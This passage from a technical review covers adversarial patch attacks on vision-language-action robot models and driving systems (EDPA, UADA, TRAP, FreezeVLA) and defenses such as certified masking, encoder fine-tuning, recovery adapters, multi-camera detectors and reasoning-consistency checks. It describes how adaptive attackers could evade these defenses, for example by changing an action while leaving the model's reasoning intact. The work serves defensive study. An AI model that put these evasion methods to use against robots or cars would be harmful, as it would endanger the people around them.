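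This check also works against adaptive attackers, who design their patch to get around it. One of the second masks always hides the patch completely, so any accepted action must be close to an action that the patch couldn't influence. The guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's goal, so it applies to a patch meant to make a robot pick up a knife as well as to one that only makes the robot fail.

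To set the tolerance τ, the researchers run the robot without attacks and, for each run, calculate the smallest τ that would let it pass. With 99 such runs and a target of at most 10% false rejections, they would set τ to the 90th smallest of these values. A larger tolerance rejects fewer clean runs but weakens the guarantee, because an accepted action may be further from the clean one.

The method has several limits:

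- The altered area must fit inside a square of fixed size in each camera's image. This excludes noise over the whole image and probably large patterns such as the tablecloth by Liu and colleagues, which filled more than half of one camera's view.
- An accepted action is close to what the model would do with a clean but partly masked image. If the masks hide the bowl, that action may still be wrong. The guarantee extends to completing the task only if the robot would also succeed when it acts on such masked images.
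- If no action passes, CertVLA returns the best candidate without a guarantee. A cautious developer could stop the arm instead.
- The model has to run many times for each decision. With nine masks, for example, the published algorithm needs at least 11 runs to accept an action and up to 91 to check every pair. At OpenVLA's usual speed, 11 runs one after another would take almost two seconds, although a powerful processor could do several at once.

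### Retraining the vision encoder

Xu and colleagues, who developed EDPA, also proposed a defense against it. They fine-tune the vision encoder E to minimize

0.5 · ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + 0.5 · ‖E(v ⊕ δ) − E₀(v)‖²,

where E₀ is the original encoder, v is a clean image and v ⊕ δ is the same image with a patch. The first term preserves the embeddings of clean images, and the second teaches the encoder to produce nearly the same embeddings when a patch is present. The patch keeps changing during training and starts afresh every 1,000 steps, so that the encoder doesn't just learn to ignore one pattern.

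The table shows OpenVLA's failure rates, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Patch | Original encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |

The fine-tuned encoder nearly eliminates the effect of a random patch, but computed patches still make most tasks fail. Under EDPA, the failure rate fell to 39.4% on the Spatial suite but only to 91.2% on Long. Without an attack, the defense changes the failure rate little on average, with results ranging from 5.3 percentage points more failures on Object to 4.1 fewer on Goal. It shouldn't slow the robot down, since the encoder keeps its original size.

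The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers recomputed the patches on the fine-tuned encoder, so these gains may not hold against an adaptive attacker. In another of their experiments, which used no defense, the average failure rate fell from 100% to 75% when they computed EDPA patches on OpenVLA's base model instead of OpenVLA itself. If they reused old patches in the defense test, some of the improvement may likewise come from the mismatch between the two encoders.

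Xu and colleagues warn that the training could also harm the encoder, because when a patch covers an important object, the encoder learns to produce the same embeddings as if the object were visible.

### What persists after the patch disappears

Even cleaning the image perfectly can't undo the movements the robot has already made. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by attacking OpenVLA-OFT with EDPA patches in simulation, removing the patch after a set time, and letting the same model continue with clean images.

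The researchers measured time from when the patch first changed the model's actions clearly more than a random patch usually did. They saved the simulation's state at that point and after one, two and five more chunks of actions, each lasting 0.4 seconds. The simulator's standard saved state omits details such as the gripper's current command, so they had to add these to make a resumed run match the original exactly.

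A robot might fail after an attack just because something blocked its view or because its actions were inaccurate. To test these explanations, the researchers ran three controls. The first used a random patch in the same place as the attack's patch. The second added random errors to the robot's actions, as large as those the attack caused. The third did the same but kept the errors pointing in one direction throughout the run.

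The table shows how often the robot completed LIBERO's Long tasks after the disturbance ended. Without any disturbance, it completed all of these runs.

| Disturbance ends after | EDPA patch | Random patch | Random errors | Errors in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 77.9% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| 0.4 seconds | 70.7% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.8 seconds | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
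| 2 seconds | 36.2% | 95.7% | 89.9% | 87.0% |

After two seconds, the robot recovered from most ordinary errors but from only about a third of the attacks. On the Goal tasks, the recovery rates were 39.3% for the attack and 85.4% to 93.3% for the controls. The attack evidently moves the robot into positions that are especially hard for the model to recover from. Neither the size of the errors nor their steady direction explains this, and the study doesn't identify what does.

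The robot might have recovered in more runs with a longer time limit. Every failed run ended because time ran out, and no object left the workspace.

The researchers also trained an adapter, a small addition to the model, on positions the attack had caused. It learns to choose the right action there while the patch is still visible. In this test, the attacked robot completed 7.7% of the Long tasks without a defense. It completed 47.4% when the adapter took over after 0.4 seconds, but only 20.5% when the adapter took over after two seconds. On the Goal tasks, success rose from 21.4% to 88.1% with the earlier takeover and to 39.3% with the later one. The adapter did not clearly reduce performance without an attack.

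Wu, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on ordinary images with patches worked about as well as the special adapter. The timing of the intervention mattered much more than the type of training. The test patches were new to the adapter, but nobody recomputed them to defeat it. The researchers also chose when to switch it on, so the results don't account for a detector's delay or mistakes.

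A defense that only cleans the image therefore has to work within about a second, and even then some runs will fail. A study of such a defense should report how long the patch affected the robot before the cleaning began. The lasting effect probably also depends on the attacker's goal. When Han and colleagues removed a patch that had frozen an arm, the arm resumed its task, but a robot that has already picked up a knife will still be holding it after the patch is removed.

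### Detectors, second sensors and safety controllers

The detector AD² was designed for driving systems that aren't VLMs. It compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, both with each other and with the previous set, because an attack often makes them inconsistent. Sahu and colleagues trained it to recognize three attacks: blur from sound waves that disturb the camera's stabilizer, colored stripes from electromagnetic interference, and digital noise that creates ghost objects.

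AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including the 1,780 without an attack, and took 0.16 milliseconds for each. The test used a different route from the training but the same three types of attack, so the perfect score is weak evidence that AD² would detect an attack it hasn't been trained on. Detectors that learn only what normal images look like did far worse. One recognized the blur every time but never recognized the ghost objects, and it classified fewer than 1% of the unaltered images as normal.

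The test also assumed that the attacker didn't know about AD². Sahu and colleagues argue that an attack adapted to evade it would be difficult because it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. This is plausible for the two attacks that use such signals, but not for the one that adds digital noise, because that attacker controls every pixel.

Their driving tests also show that a model that merges data from several sensors can still fail when the data from one is wrong. Transfuser's score collapsed under constant blur even though the attack affected only the cameras. A separate system that compares the objects detected by the camera with those detected by another sensor might do better, but the study doesn't test one.

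Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts its actions, and the researchers credit it with limiting the damage from attacks. However, the controller also made the car so cautious that it ran out of time even without an attack. Its protection was incomplete, since blurring every image still lowered the driving score from 74.2 to 1.5.

### Are fine-grained attacks harder to detect?

There is no strong reason to expect image-level defenses to work much better against coarse attacks than fine-grained ones, or the reverse. A detector that measures reconstruction errors responds to the adversarial pattern, whatever effect the attacker wants. The attack's strength probably matters more, since Peng and colleagues attribute many of their detector's mistakes to the weakest attacks. Fine-grained attacks may therefore be slightly harder to detect, because they try to leave the other objects in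 the scene unchanged, and *ADVEDM* found that noise above a certain strength starts to disturb those objects. But none of the defense studies above compares the two kinds of attack at equal strength.

The difference should be much larger for checks on the model's output, because a valid but incorrect decision looks normal, unlike an invalid one. The table shows how well four checks should work against different attacks. These predictions are based on how the attacks work, not on test results.

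| Attack | Is the output a valid decision? | Does the reasoning fit the instruction? | Does the action fit the reasoning? | Does a second sensor detect the same objects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner describes a bowl of fruit | Detects it | Detects it | No action to check | Detects it |
| The planner misses a truck | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| The robot reaches for a knife instead of a carrot | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
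| The car changes its path but not its explanation | Misses it | Misses it | May detect it | Misses it |

The missing truck is the hardest case for checks within the model. If the planner reports only a green light and decides to accelerate, its instruction, reasoning and action all agree. Only information from outside the model, such as a lidar measurement or a separately trained object detector, can show that something is missing.

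In the knife example, the objects are all real, but the robot has chosen the wrong one. The attack shows up in the model's reasoning, because the model draws a box around a knife after a request for a carrot. A program that compares the request with the boxed object could stop the arm before it moves. This check only works if the model outputs its reasoning, and an adaptive attacker could try to change the action while leaving the reasoning correct.

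Feng and colleagues' attack on Alpamayo already does something similar. Comparing the model's explanation with its planned path might not reveal the attack, because the explanations are vague. Comparing the planned path with the positions of nearby vehicles would be a more direct check.

A system could also reword each instruction several times and compare the resulting actions. Paraphrasing removed most of TRAP's effect on InstructVLA, so disagreement between the actions could indicate an attack. This check would add a model run for each rewording, and it may not stop an adaptive attacker, since ADvLM and FreezeVLA already compute their noise for many wordings at once.

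Tests of defenses against fine-grained attacks are rare. The closest is NutVLM's test with patches on traffic signs, where each patch affects one object. Covering the patch with gray improved the answers about the sign, but the gray area can also hide the sign. Peng and colleagues found that the benefit shrank as the patches grew, and they didn't measure whether the model still perceived the rest of the scene correctly. The results for RECLAIM, the fine-tuned encoder and the recovery adapter all concern patches that make a robot fail. Patches like those in *One Patch, Many Policies*, which target how a robot handles an object the attacker chooses, would be a harder and more informative test.
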